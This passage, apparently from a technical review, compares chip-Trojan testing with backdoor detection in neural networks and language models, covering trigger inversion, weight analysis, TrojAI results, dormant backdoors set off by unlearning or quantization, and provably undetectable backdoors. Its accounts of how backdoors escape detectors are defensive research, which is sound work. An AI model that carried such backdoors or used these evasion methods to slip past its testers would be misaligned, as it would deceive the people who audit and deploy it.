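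The deployments are also simulated. The same researchers play the attacker, the developer and the person who handles deletion requests, and the developer always unlearns the data the attacker wants removed. In real use, a company might combine requests from many people or add new data between releases. Huang and colleagues report that backdoors tend to fade as a network learns from new data, although in their tests a backdoor activated by unlearning lasted about four times as long as an ordinary one.

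A company might also delete the stored record without changing the released network. The backdoor then stays inactive until the company retrains the network. Di and colleagues read guidance from the British privacy regulator and a case brought by the US Federal Trade Commission as signs that the duty to delete may extend to trained models. If so, these attacks will become easier to carry out as companies comply.

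No published work appears to show the full attack on a language model, in which a contributor plants a dormant backdoor in the training data and activates it through a deletion request. The review of attacks through unlearning in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists no examples, but it does list an extension to federated learning, in which participants train a shared model without pooling their data. *BadFU* (2025) describes a federated attack in which one malicious participant supplies both groups of records.

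Several papers describe related attacks on language models. In *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) chose deletion requests that made models with up to eight billion weights give wrong answers backed by plausible reasoning, although nobody had planted a backdoor in the models beforehand. In *Forgetting to Forget* (2025), a trigger brings back knowledge that a model was supposed to have unlearned, but the attacker carries out the unlearning, which a data contributor cannot do. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) describes malicious behaviour that appears only after quantization, the common practice of storing a model's weights less precisely to save memory. This behaviour also stays hidden until after testing, but it requires neither deletion nor a trigger in the input.

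The argument about exact unlearning applies to language models as well as image classifiers, because it depends only on which records remain. But retraining a large language model costs so much that its developer would probably use an approximate method. Experiments would have to establish whether camouflage records can suppress a backdoor in such a model, and whether approximate unlearning would then activate it.

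None of these works reports a real attack of this kind. An investigator might have trouble recognising one, because by the time the backdoor was active, the developer would have deleted the records that kept it dormant.

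## How do chip testers look for a trigger they do not know?

A tester who knew a hardware Trojan's trigger could check a chip for it with one input. Since the attacker keeps the trigger secret, the tester must choose inputs that would set off as many possible triggers as time allows. Most methods for choosing these inputs assume the attacker built the trigger from rare nodes, which are points inside the circuit that seldom take one of their two logic values.

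### The size of the search

Trying every possible Trojan is impractical even for a tiny circuit. The benchmark circuit c880 has only 451 gates, but there are about 1.7 billion ways to choose four of their outputs as a trigger, and each trigger could corrupt any of several hundred signals. Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that triggers of up to four nodes allow about 10<sup>9</sup> triggers and 10<sup>11</sup> distinct Trojans. A computer that simulated a thousand Trojans a second would need about three years to simulate them all.

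Considering only rare nodes doesn't narrow the search enough. Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues (2022) calculate in *DETERRENT* that a circuit with 150 rare nodes still has about 20 million possible four-node triggers. The tester doesn't need a separate input for each one, because an input that gives ten rare nodes their rare values at the same time sets off all 210 four-node triggers that an attacker could build from those ten. An input that does this for 50 rare nodes sets off 230,300. The practical problem is therefore to find a fairly short list of inputs that produce many rare values at once, in many different combinations.

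Circuits without Trojans contain many nodes that rarely take one of their two values. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. If each input is independently 1 half the time, the output is 1 a quarter of the time. If that output and a third such input feed a second AND gate, the second gate outputs 1 an eighth of the time. Jayasena and Mishra (2023) use calculations like this in *Design for Trust Utilizing Rareness Reduction* to explain why long chains of the same kind of gate produce very rare values.

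### How MERO generates tests

MERO, which Chakraborty and colleagues published in 2009, is short for "multiple excitation of rare occurrence". To use it, a tester needs a golden reference, in this case the circuit's list of gates without any Trojan. The procedure has five steps:

1. Simulate the circuit on 100,000 random input patterns, each a string of 0s and 1s, and record how often each node is 0 and how often it is 1.
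2. List the rare nodes, meaning those whose less common value has a probability below some threshold. Chakraborty and colleagues mostly used 0.2, which made about a quarter of the nodes in their circuits rare.
3. For each random pattern, count how many rare nodes take their rare values, and put the patterns with the highest counts first.
4. Go through the patterns in that order, flipping one bit at a time. Keep a flip if it gives more rare nodes their rare values, and otherwise undo it. Leave out of the count any node that has already taken its rare value N times.
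5. Add the altered pattern to the test set if it gives at least one unfinished node its rare value. Stop when every rare node has taken its rare value N times, or when the random patterns run out.

Suppose the pattern 0110 gives two rare nodes their rare values. The tester flips the first bit to get 1110. In simulation, three rare nodes now take their rare values, so the tester keeps the change. Flipping the second bit gives 1010, which leaves only one rare node at its rare value, so the tester undoes that flip and moves on to the third bit.

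The tester never aims at a particular trigger, but hopes that if three nodes have each taken their rare values a thousand times, all three will have done so together at least once. On two circuits that Chakraborty and colleagues examined closely, raising N, the number of times each node takes its rare value, above about 200 found few more Trojans. They used 1,000 in most of their experiments.

### How often will the trigger fire?

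A short calculation shows when that hope is reasonable. Suppose a trigger needs q rare nodes to take their rare values together, and node i does so with probability p<sub>i</sub>. Over T patterns, the expected number of times that node i takes its rare value is T·p<sub>i</sub>. The rarest node needs the most patterns, so call it node 1. For it to reach N occurrences, T must be at least N/p<sub>1</sub>, or

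T = c·N/p<sub>1</sub>

where c is 1 or more and allows for extra patterns. Let P be the probability that all q rare values coincide. The expected number of times the trigger fires is then

S = P·T = c·N·P/p<sub>1</sub>

If the nodes vary independently, P is p<sub>1</sub>·p<sub>2</sub>·…·p<sub>q</sub>. The p<sub>1</sub> cancels, which leaves

S = c·N·p<sub>2</sub>·…·p<sub>q</sub>

Each node the attacker adds to the trigger therefore multiplies S by another small number. The table gives S for c = 1 and N = 1,000, assuming all trigger nodes have the same probability.

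| Probability of each rare value | Two-node trigger | Four-node trigger | Eight-node trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 8 | 0.013 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.001 | 10<sup>-11</sup> |

A tester can be confident of setting off a two-node trigger in either row. A four-node trigger should fire about eight times if each node's probability is 0.2. If it is 0.01, the tester would have to raise N from a thousand to a million to expect even one firing, which would take about 100 million patterns. Even then, if the patterns are independent, there is a 37 per cent chance that the trigger never fires.

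The formula is only a rough guide, because MERO is designed to favour patterns in which many rare values coincide, and because nodes in a real circuit share inputs and so are seldom independent. But Chakraborty and colleagues found in simulations that, as the formula predicts, longer triggers and rarer nodes both made Trojans harder to activate.

A sequential Trojan may need its condition to occur more than once. The three-bit counter described earlier needs eight occurrences, so an S of 8 would only just be enough on average. Chakraborty and colleagues tested counters with up to 32 states, which advanced on a two-node condition. On three larger circuits, MERO's tests detected 94 per cent of Trojans with no counter and 88 per cent of those with 32 states. Random patterns detected 93 and 78 per cent respectively. These counters never go backwards, and the researchers warn that their results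 might not carry over to a Trojan that can return to an earlier state.

### What MERO found and missed

Chakraborty and colleagues measured success in two ways. Trigger coverage is the share of Trojans whose triggers fire during the test. Trojan coverage is the share that the tester detects, which also requires a wrong value to reach a place where the tester can read it. They estimated both by simulating randomly chosen Trojans in eight benchmark circuits, with 100,000 for each of the five combinational circuits and 10,000 for each of the three sequential ones. They discarded any Trojan whose trigger no input could set off. The averages for four-node triggers, in per cent, were as follows.

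| Test patterns | Trigger coverage | Trojan coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fault tests | 19.69 | 13.37 |
| 100,000 random patterns | 88.73 | 72.30 |
| MERO | 93.50 | 82.78 |

The standard tests do badly because they are designed to find "stuck-at" faults, in which a wire is permanently 0 or permanently 1. A tester can find such a fault by setting that one wire to the opposite value and checking an output, so the tests do not need to make four rare values occur at once.

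MERO's advantage over random patterns is smaller and inconsistent. On c6288, random patterns detected 97.81 per cent of the Trojans and MERO's detected 89.88 per cent. Random patterns also did better on c3540, by about five percentage points. MERO's clearer advantage is that its tests are shorter. They averaged 14,534 patterns, about 85 per cent fewer than the 100,000 random patterns, although the researchers measured this with two-node triggers. A shorter test matters when a factory has to run it on every chip. Generating and evaluating the tests took more than 13 hours per circuit on average on the computers of the time, but the tester only has to generate them once for each design.

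About one Trojan in ten fired during MERO's tests without the tester detecting it. This can happen when another part of the circuit masks the error. Suppose the payload changes a signal from 0 to 1, and the signal feeds an AND gate whose other input is 0. The gate outputs 0 either way, so the tester sees the correct answer and passes the chip.

MERO chooses patterns for the rare values they produce and does not account for where an error would go. Chakraborty and colleagues tried two remedies on another small circuit, c432. Counting the nodes whose values the tester could observe, as well as the rare ones, raised Trojan coverage by 6.5 per cent. Adding five well-placed points where a tester could read internal signals raised it by about 4 per cent, but these points must be built into the design before manufacture.

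### Better ways to combine rare values

MERO did much worse in later tests on harder Trojans. In *Improved Test Pattern Generation for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2015), Saha, Chakraborty and colleagues tested it on Trojans whose whole trigger had a probability of one in a million or less. On c7552, a circuit of about 2,000 gates, MERO set off fewer than half of them at every rareness threshold they tried. They attributed this partly to MERO changing only one bit at a time, which leaves most possible patterns unexplored.

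The replacement method starts with a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of test patterns over many generations by swapping sections between pairs of patterns, flipping occasional bits at random and keeping the patterns that score best. A pattern scores higher if it gives many rare nodes their rare values, with a bonus for setting off a trigger that few other patterns have reached. For the 5 to 10 per cent of sampled triggers that remain, the tester uses a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for an input meeting a given logical condition. Any input it finds becomes a new test pattern. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the trigger can never fire and the tester can discard it.

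The last stage deals with masked errors. For each trigger, the researchers simulated errors at possible payload locations and kept the patterns that carried those errors to an output. The new tests detected an average of 66 per cent of Trojans across eight circuits, compared with 35 per cent for a similar number of MERO patterns. But they detected only 38 per cent on the largest circuit, which had about 22,000 gates.

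*Scalable Activation of Rare Triggers in Hardware Trojans* (Lyu and Mishra, 2021) presents a more direct way to combine rare values. The method uses a graph in which each point is a rare node, and a line joins two points if some input gives both nodes their rare values. The nodes of any working trigger must form a clique, a group of points that are all joined to each other. The tester picks large cliques at random and, for each one, uses a solver to search for a single input that gives all its nodes their rare values.

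A clique may still have no input that gives all its nodes their rare values at once. In Lyu and Mishra's example, any two of the nodes A, B and D can take their rare values together, but all three cannot. The solver checks for this. When it finds an input for a large clique, that one input covers every trigger an attacker could build from the clique's nodes.

Lyu and Mishra also showed that the N in MERO can be misleading. On a small circuit called c5315, every rare node took its rare value at least 1,000 times, yet only 50.6 per cent of the triggers fired. On most of the other circuits, MERO missed its target because it hardly ever activated the rarest nodes, which an attacker would have most reason to choose.

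In *DETERRENT*, Gohil and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The program starts with one rare node and adds others. Its reward grows with the square of the number of nodes that one input can activate together, so it learns to assemble large groups. A solver then finds an input that activates all the nodes in a group. For four-node triggers, coverage averaged 95.75 per cent over four circuits, compared with 83.5 per cent for clique sampling.

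The researchers also report that their tests were 169 times shorter on average, but nearly all of that comes from two unusual circuits, where six or eight patterns replaced several thousand. On the other five circuits in the average, the tests were 1.01 to 5.08 times shorter. They also measured only whether triggers fired, so some of these Trojans might have gone undetected because their errors never reached an output.

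### Larger circuits and chips without plans

The largest circuit in *DETERRENT* was a simple processor with 23,511 gates. Commercial chips are far larger, so the tester has more rare nodes to track and more combinations to consider, and each simulation takes longer.

Jayasena and Mishra, in *Scalable Detection of Hardware Trojans using ATPG-based Activation of Rare Events*, tried to overcome this by using the commercial software that already generates factory tests. They enter each rare value into the software as a stuck-at fault, which the software is very good at finding. In their experiments, MERO failed once a design had more than about 100,000 signals, and clique sampling could not process a complete encryption circuit with about 91,000. Their own clique-based method achieved 91 per cent coverage on that circuit.

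It did less well on complete processor cores. After five or six days of computing for each, coverage was 59 per cent on a core with about 353,000 signals and 55 per cent on one with about 498,000. Even these figures are for a reduced problem, because the experiment considered only the 130 rarest signals. The larger core had 19,481 signals that took their rare value less than one per cent of the time.

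The designer can make the tester's work easier by leaving fewer places to hide a Trojan. In *Design for Trust Utilizing Rareness Reduction*, Jayasena and Mishra simplify circuits without changing what they do. One of their examples computes AB + BC(B + C), where AB means A AND B, and a plus sign means OR. The shorter circuit (A + C)B gives the same answer for every input, but its rarest value has a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.18. They found that testing was faster and detected more Trojans on designs with fewer rare values. The designer still has to meet targets for speed and power, which may rule out the simplest circuit.

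All these methods require the circuit's design, which the buyer of a finished processor usually doesn't have. Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *COVERT*, cite a 2022 report that about 98 per cent of the microelectronic components in defence applications are off-the-shelf products. In place of the missing design, they study a public one that runs the same instructions. They simulate ordinary programs on it to find rare events, such as an unusual combination of memory errors. A language model then writes a short program to cause each event. If the program fails, the model receives the error report and tries again.

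Hasan and colleagues used the events from one open-source processor to produce programs, then ran them on two others, which stood in for chips whose designs a buyer could not see. The programs activated more than 80 per cent of triggers based on the rarest 5 per cent of events. One of the two processors used different instructions, although its general design was similar. These results are encouraging, but a commercial processor may contain features that no public design has, and an attacker could use those for the trigger.

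Other researchers do not try to activate the Trojan. In *ADVERSARIAL*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2026) translate a circuit into a network of simple AND gates and inverters, and train a model to learn which connections are normal in that circuit. They rank the gates by how unusual their connections look, so that an engineer can inspect the most unusual first. The method needs neither a trigger nor a golden reference, and it worked on designs with up to 9.87 million nodes. It needs the list of gates, so it can find a Trojan that came with a licensed block of circuitry but not one that the foundry added. It could also miss a Trojan that resembled the surrounding circuit closely enough, though the researchers think such a Trojan would be very hard to build.

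### Measuring power instead of outputs

A Trojan's extra gates use electricity and give off heat even when its trigger has not fired. A tester may therefore be able to detect them from physical measurements of the chip, known as side channels, without knowing or activating the trigger. Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues (2007) proposed doing this with "fingerprints".

The tester measures the power use, temperature or electromagnetic emissions of a few chips from a batch. These measurements are used to build a fingerprint of a normal chip, including a statistical model of the noise. The tester then takes those chips apart to make sure they are genuine, and checks statistically whether each remaining chip's measurements fit the fingerprint.

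An attacker might have altered only some of the batch, so the tester uses the dismantled chips as a golden reference for the rest. But if the inspectors miss a Trojan in those chips, its power use becomes part of the fingerprint, and the test will treat other chips with the same Trojan as normal.

In simulations, Agrawal and colleagues detected Trojans between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth the size of the main circuit. In a chip with ten million gates, a ten-thousandth is still a thousand gates, and a simple Trojan needs only a few. The researchers expected that finding smaller Trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require changes to how companies design chips.

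The main difficulty is that natural variation between chips can easily exceed the effect of a few extra gates. Popryho and colleagues point out in their 2025 work on large designs that even when measurements look wrong, they seldom show where on the chip the problem is.

Tests like MERO's are most useful for small Trojans, which are the hardest to detect by measuring power. A Trojan's size does not affect whether its trigger fires, so a tester can catch one made of three gates if the right input comes up. A large Trojan with a very long trigger may never fire in a test, but it uses more power. The two methods also work well together. Lyu and Mishra describe a small Trojan that changes the activity of at most five signals while it is inactive. Once it fires, its payload also disturbs signals elsewhere in the circuit, which makes the difference in power use easier to measure. Even partial activation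 can help, so a tester might run MERO's patterns while measuring the chip's power.

### What rare-activation testing assumes

Testing for rare values, like any other check, can only find a Trojan that is already in the thing being tested. Chakraborty and colleagues generate their test patterns from a clean design and apply them to finished chips. That is the right order if they suspect the foundry, because a foundry would add the Trojan during manufacturing.

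The trigger also has to be able to occur during the test. Chakraborty and colleagues assume that its probability is above zero, because an attacker would hardly bother with a Trojan that never fires. That is reasonable, but some triggers that can occur in use cannot occur on the test bench. Chakraborty and colleagues exclude triggers that respond to heat, for example, and a counter might need more steps than the test has patterns. A dormant backdoor in a neural network is a more extreme case, because its trigger has little effect until somebody deletes the right training records.

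Even when the trigger fires, the tester has to recognise that the result is wrong, usually by simulating the clean design on the same input and comparing its outputs with the chip's. A payload that leaks a secret key through tiny changes in power use might leave every output correct, so this comparison would not reveal it.

An attacker can most easily violate the assumption that triggers use rare nodes. In *TroLL*, Liu, Jayasena and colleagues (2023) built Trojans whose triggers were rare combinations of common values. They inserted these into three circuits, along with ordinary Trojans for comparison. MERO and clique sampling detected between 83 and 100 per cent of the Trojans that used rare nodes. When the new triggers depended on 16 input bits, the two methods detected at most 8 per cent, and with 24 bits they detected none. Both methods did worse than random patterns on most of the new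 Trojans because they steered the tests towards rare values, which the attacker had avoided.

The researchers then adapted both methods to look for combinations of common values as well as rare ones. The adapted version of MERO detected between 59 and 85 per cent of the Trojans with 16-bit triggers, but no more than 1 per cent of those with 24-bit triggers. Knowing how the attacker chose the trigger helped only when the trigger was fairly short. There are nearly 17 million possible combinations of 24 bits, so 100,000 random patterns would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of including the right one. Each extra bit in the trigger roughly halves that chance, so the test would have to be about twice as long to keep the chance the same.

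## Can testing the trained network find a backdoor, active or dormant?

Like a chip tester, someone testing a neural network for backdoors doesn't know the attacker's trigger. But a tester with a copy of the network can read every weight and calculate how a small change to any pixel would affect the output. Tests that use this access catch many ordinary backdoors. Dormant backdoors are harder to catch because they barely work during testing.

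### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion means searching for an input pattern that would act as a trigger in a model. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, presented an early version in 2019. It relies on a backdoor giving the network a shortcut to one class. In the airplane example, a nine-pixel patch turns any picture into an "airplane", whereas turning any picture into a "truck" should take a much larger change. The tester therefore estimates the smallest such change for each class and looks for one that is suspiciously small.

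A candidate trigger has two parts. The pattern, Δ, gives the colour of each pixel. The mask, m, gives each pixel a number from 0 (keep the original picture) to 1 (replace it with the pattern). Adding the candidate to a picture x produces

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

For each class y, the tester takes a set of clean pictures and looks for the m and Δ that minimise

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

The loss, ℓ, is small when the network f assigns the label y to the altered pictures. The sum of the mask values, |m|, is roughly the number of pixels replaced. The number λ sets the balance between making the trigger work and keeping it small. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that each candidate trigger worked on more than 99 per cent of the pictures.

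The tester then computes an anomaly index for each class, which is the distance between its trigger size and the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations. Suppose that, across ten classes, the median size is 75 pixels and the median distance from it is 10. If the trigger for "airplane" needs only 12 pixels, its index is (75 − 12) / 14.826, or about 4.2. Wang and colleagues treated any trigger smaller than the median with an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor.

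The six backdoored networks tested recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, and the clean versions were all below 2. The search did not always recover the attacker's trigger. In one face-recognition network, the attacker's square covered about 3,500 pixels, but the search found a pattern of about 300 pixels in a different part of the picture. Both patterns set off the backdoor.

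An attacker can make the search fail by using a large trigger. In 32-by-32-pixel images of traffic signs, square triggers larger than 14 by 14 pixels no longer stood out. A backdoor that works only on images from one class is also harder to find, because the tester has to run a separate search for each pair of original and target classes. With 43 kinds of sign, that means 1,806 searches instead of 43.

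The closest chip-testing method to trigger inversion is a search for test patterns, such as MERO, which keeps a change to an input if it makes more signals in the circuit take their rare values. Chip testers have the advantage of a golden reference, which shows whether an output is wrong, and a solver, which can prove that no input will set off a particular trigger. When trigger inversion finds no small trigger, this does not prove that none exists, because the search can stop at a pattern that no slight change would improve, even though a much better one exists. *Pick your Poison* (2023) notes that this can make Neural Cleanse miss even the simple patches it was designed to find.

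### Looking for traces in the weights

Weight analysis doesn't use any inputs. The tester calculates statistics from the network's weights, such as the average and spread in each layer, and gives them to a second program trained on examples of clean and backdoored networks.

Reese and colleagues describe one trace that such a program could find. If a trigger works on any picture, the network has to assign a much wider range of pictures to the target class than to other classes. In many networks, this gives the target class an unusually large total weight in the final layer, which the tester can detect with a standard outlier test.

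Weight analysis resembles the power fingerprints that Agrawal and colleagues proposed for chips. In both, the tester looks for side effects of a hidden function without activating it, and learns what is normal from trusted examples. But chips made from one design are nearly alike, while two clean networks that started from different random weights can do the same job with very different final weights. Swapping two neurons (the small computing units that make up a layer) along with their connections also rearranges the weights without changing any answer.

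Sorting the weights by size before comparing them removes the effect of this order. Reese and colleagues measure the benefit with ROC-AUC, which shows how well a detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones (1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing). Sorting raised the score from 0.54 to 0.87 for networks that read handwritten digits, and from 0.44 to 0.90 for networks that recognise traffic signs.

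If an attacker has modified a public network, the tester can use the original as a golden reference and subtract its weights, which makes the problem much easier. But a collector who trains a network from scratch has no such original. Weight analysis also never produces a trigger as evidence, only a probability that the network has a backdoor.

### Pruning silent neurons

A backdoor may use neurons that ordinary pictures seldom activate. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) investigated a defence based on this. The defender runs clean pictures through the network, notes which neurons stay inactive, and prunes them by fixing their output at zero.

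Silent neurons resemble rare nodes in a circuit, and pruning them resembles Jayasena and Mishra's circuit simplification, which leaves an attacker fewer rare nodes to use. An engineer can prove that a simplified circuit gives the same answers as the original, but pruning has no such guarantee. When Wang and colleagues pruned a traffic-sign network, its accuracy fell rapidly. An attacker who expects pruning can also try to put the backdoor in neurons that the network needs for ordinary pictures.

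Wang and colleagues pruned more selectively by first recovering a trigger and then removing the neurons that responded to it most. In the traffic-sign network, the top 1 per cent of neurons in one layer were enough to set off the backdoor. But they had to remove nearly 30 per cent to stop it, because other neurons could also set it off, and this lowered accuracy by five percentage points.

Pruning can also seem to work when it hasn't. In one face-recognition network, removing 30 per cent of the neurons reduced the success rate of the recovered trigger to 10 per cent, but the attacker's own trigger still worked 87 per cent of the time. A defender would know only the recovered trigger and might think the pruning had worked.

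Another possible repair is fine-tuning, which means training the network a little more. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg found that neither pruning nor fine-tuning was enough by itself. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on clean pictures left attack success rates above 93 per cent in all four networks with backdoors planted through poisoned data. Adding the recovered trigger to some of the pictures, while keeping their correct labels, reduced the rates to below 7 per cent, but this method depends on finding a trigger first.

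### TrojAI's hidden models

Researchers who build their own backdoored networks can end up designing a detector that works only on those networks. The TrojAI programme reduced this risk by hiding the test models from the teams that built detectors.

The programme's evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. For each round, they published some labelled models for the teams to learn from. The teams submitted their detectors as software, and NIST ran them on hidden models using machines with no internet connection. A team could submit again after about 12 hours and might gradually tune its detector to the hidden models, so in many rounds the evaluators kept a third set of models to check for this.

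Weight analysis did well on many tasks. One team's detector had a ROC-AUC of at least 0.95 in five of seven rounds, covering malware detection, question answering and simple game-playing programs. It scored 0.75 on models that locate objects in pictures and 0.72 on another malware task. A different form of weight analysis scored only 0.51 to 0.56 on the object-location models, where the best rival detector reached 0.93.

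Reese and colleagues found that detection by weight analysis weakened as models grew, even when the dataset and type of trigger stayed the same. They explain that a small network needs large changes to a few weights to store a backdoor, while a large network can spread it over many tiny changes. A large network trained on a simple task has the most spare capacity. They add that the comparison is imperfect, because the larger networks also had different architectures and because a detector with more weights to consider needs more example models. The evaluators published about 1,000 example models in the first round but only about a dozen in each of the language-model detection rounds.

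Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially for the larger models in later rounds, although it takes far more computing. The programme's teams also extended it to more complicated backdoors. In one, a model that answers questions about pictures misbehaves only when the picture and the question each contain a trigger. Searching for both triggers together raised the ROC-AUC from 0.6 to 0.92.

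These results may not carry over to new kinds of model. Many detectors were sensitive to details such as how long the evaluators had trained a model, and a method that worked on images often failed on text. TrojAI left out methods that look for poisoned records, because the buyer of a model often cannot see its training data. A company that collected the data itself could also use those methods.

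### False alarms from clean models

The "natural" Trojans described earlier caused false alarms throughout the programme. Trigger inversion finds any small pattern that reliably leads to one class, whether or not an attacker put it there. In a CIFAR-10 example from *Pick your Poison*, the trigger that Neural Cleanse recovered looked like a real airplane. Even a network without a backdoor can classify a picture of a frog as an airplane if an airplane is pasted onto it.

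The choice of threshold matters too. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) reports that an anomaly index threshold of 2 sometimes gives a very high rate of false alarms. Even in Wang and colleagues' own experiments, the method wrongly flagged 23 classes in one backdoored network that recognised 1,283 faces.

TrojAI's evaluators tried to make planted and natural triggers easier to tell apart. They trained their models to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause mistakes in a network without a backdoor. They also required high accuracy, since a model that often confuses two classes can look as if it has a backdoor. False alarms still occurred, and the teams had to design filters to remove them.

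A recovered trigger alone is therefore poor evidence that a data contributor poisoned the dataset.

### Why repairs remain incomplete

TrojAI scored attempts to remove backdoors with a measure called fidelity. If A is the attack success rate and B is the benign accuracy, then

fidelity = (A<sub>before</sub> − A<sub>after</sub>) / A<sub>before</sub> × B<sub>after</sub> / B<sub>before</sub>

A repair that removes the backdoor completely and does no other damage has a fidelity of 1. Wang and colleagues' best repair of their traffic-sign network reduced the attack success rate from 97.40 to 0.14 per cent and benign accuracy from 96.51 to 92.91 per cent, which gives a fidelity of 0.96. For language models, TrojAI replaced benign accuracy with the score on a general-knowledge test. The best fidelity on its leaderboard in late 2024 was 0.52.

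The evaluators could calculate these scores because they had planted the backdoors and knew the triggers. A real defender can test a repair only against the triggers it has found. Wang and colleagues gave a network nine triggers for one class, and their first round of searching and repairing dealt with only one. After three rounds, all nine worked less than 5 per cent of the time. But a defender who did not know how many triggers there were could not tell when to stop.

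Repairing a model just in case is not free either, since the process usually costs some accuracy even if the model was clean.

### Large language models

Trigger inversion is harder on a language model than on an image model, where a tester can make a pixel slightly brighter and see whether the result improves. Words can't be adjusted in such small steps. A trigger can also be a topic or something earlier in the conversation rather than a fixed phrase. Reese and colleagues say these difficulties make traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for today's largest models.

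TrojAI's language models had at most nine billion weights, and its 2024 "pretrain" round used fixed phrases as triggers. Detection worked well under these conditions. One method looked for pairs of phrases in which the first made the second far more likely, as happens when a model has memorised a trigger and its response. It scored a perfect 1.0, but the round had only 12 test models.

The evaluators also studied linear probes, which detect a backdoor while it is active. They built each probe by recording the model's internal values with the backdoor active and inactive, then taking the difference between the two averages. This difference gave a direction, and they could check how far the model's state on a new input lay along it. Across backdoors from the first 40 models they examined, the best probe for each backdoor had a median ROC-AUC of 0.993.

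When the comparison text ended with the same last word as the trigger, a probe at the model's input did no better than guessing, but probes a few layers further in worked well, so they were not simply recognising part of the trigger phrase. The probes were less reliable, at 0.865 on average, when the evaluators had trained the model to produce the malicious text at any point after the trigger rather than immediately after it. Building a probe requires examples that contain the trigger, so a probe could warn of a known backdoor while the model is in use but could not find an unknown one before release.

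### Backdoors that seldom work

Most of these tests used backdoors that worked nearly every time. Reese and colleagues report a study of weaker ones, which is the closest TrojAI came to testing dormant backdoors.

The study's first part used models that answer questions about a passage of text. The evaluators measured each backdoor's strength with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and here shows how closely the model's answers to triggered questions match the answers the attacker wanted. Models in the official test had to score above 0.75 on both clean and triggered questions. For the new test, the evaluators used models they had left out of the official one, which did well on clean questions but had weak backdoors. Most scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on triggered questions, and none scored above 0.6.

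They then ran every detector that teams had submitted up to March 2024. The median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05, so most detectors found the weak backdoors almost as well as the strong ones. The size of a detector's fall was not strongly linked to its original score.

The language-model results were much less encouraging. In the official round, every trigger had to work more than 95 per cent of the time. The evaluators examined 40 other models and found 12 that had kept their general ability but had only triggers that worked less often than that. Four detectors that had scored a perfect 1.0 on the official models had widely varying scores on these weaker backdoors, and the worst scored close to chance.

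Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate. "Low" also meant anything below 95 per cent, so some of these backdoors may have worked most of the time. If so, a modest weakening was enough to defeat a detector that had looked perfect.

The two results suggest that detectors can sometimes find a backdoor with a low attack success rate, but that a detector's good score on strong backdoors is little evidence of how it will do on weak ones. Neither result shows how well these detectors would do on dormant backdoors, because TrojAI's weak backdoors came from ordinary poisoning that only partly succeeded, whereas camouflage records train a network to give the correct answer when the trigger is present.

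### Why a dormant backdoor passes

Three published detectors, including Neural Cleanse, did not flag the dormant networks built by Alam and colleagues. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that works on nearly every picture, but after training on the camouflage records, the network usually does not respond to the attacker's patch. In the ten-class example, suppose the smallest pattern that reliably produces "airplane" grows from 12 pixels to 55. The anomaly index then drops from about 4.2 to 1.3, below the threshold of 2. The other two detectors rely on triggered pictures producing unusual behaviour, and most of those pictures no longer do.

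A network with a dormant backdoor has almost none of the backdoor's behaviour when it is tested. The network that will have that behaviour does not exist until the developer unlearns the camouflage records. A hardware Trojan, by contrast, is physically on the chip throughout the test, so a longer test or a better instrument might reveal it.

Quantization, which stores a network's weights less precisely, can activate a backdoor, so a test's result can depend on when it is run. In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), Neural Cleanse generally gave the original networks an index below 2 when it ran stably. After quantization, the index was above 2 for all four reported combinations of dataset and network, although the recovered triggers seldom resembled the real ones. A developer can guard against this by testing a quantized copy before release. Nobody can prepare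 an equivalent copy for a deletion without knowing which records someone will ask to delete, so the useful scan would have to come after the request.

But the trigger still works occasionally in a dormant network, and TrojAI's question-answering results suggest that a detector could sometimes find such traces. Alam and colleagues did not test weight analysis, so a detector trained on examples of dormant networks might do better than the three they tried.

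### Can a backdoor be undetectable in principle?

Some backdoors may escape any practical test. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that certain attackers can plant such backdoors, assuming, as is standard in cryptography, that some calculations are too hard for any realistic computer.

One of their constructions uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. A malicious trainer adds a check for a valid signature to the model, and the backdoor responds only to inputs that contain one. A tester who can only send inputs and read the outputs would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor.

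Another construction hides a backdoor even from a tester who has the architecture, weights and training data. It applies to certain methods that begin by choosing random features, which are randomly selected calculations on the input. The trainer uses the required data and procedure, but secretly chooses the supposedly random numbers so that they contain a backdoor. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient test can distinguish these numbers from truly random ones.

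Both attackers control part of the training process, which someone who only contributes data does not. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows why this matters. Let V be the attacker's secret rule, so that V(x) = 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker poisons a training set S with examples labelled according to V. If the attack works, the trained model responds to triggered inputs and not to others, which means that training has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and obtain

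h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

where B is 1 if the backdoor responds to x and 0 if it does not. Suppose the backdoor fails on a share ε<sub>1</sub> of triggered inputs and responds wrongly to a share ε<sub>0</sub> of the others. The defender's version of the rule is then wrong on at most the larger of those two shares of inputs. It follows that a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to plant in this way.

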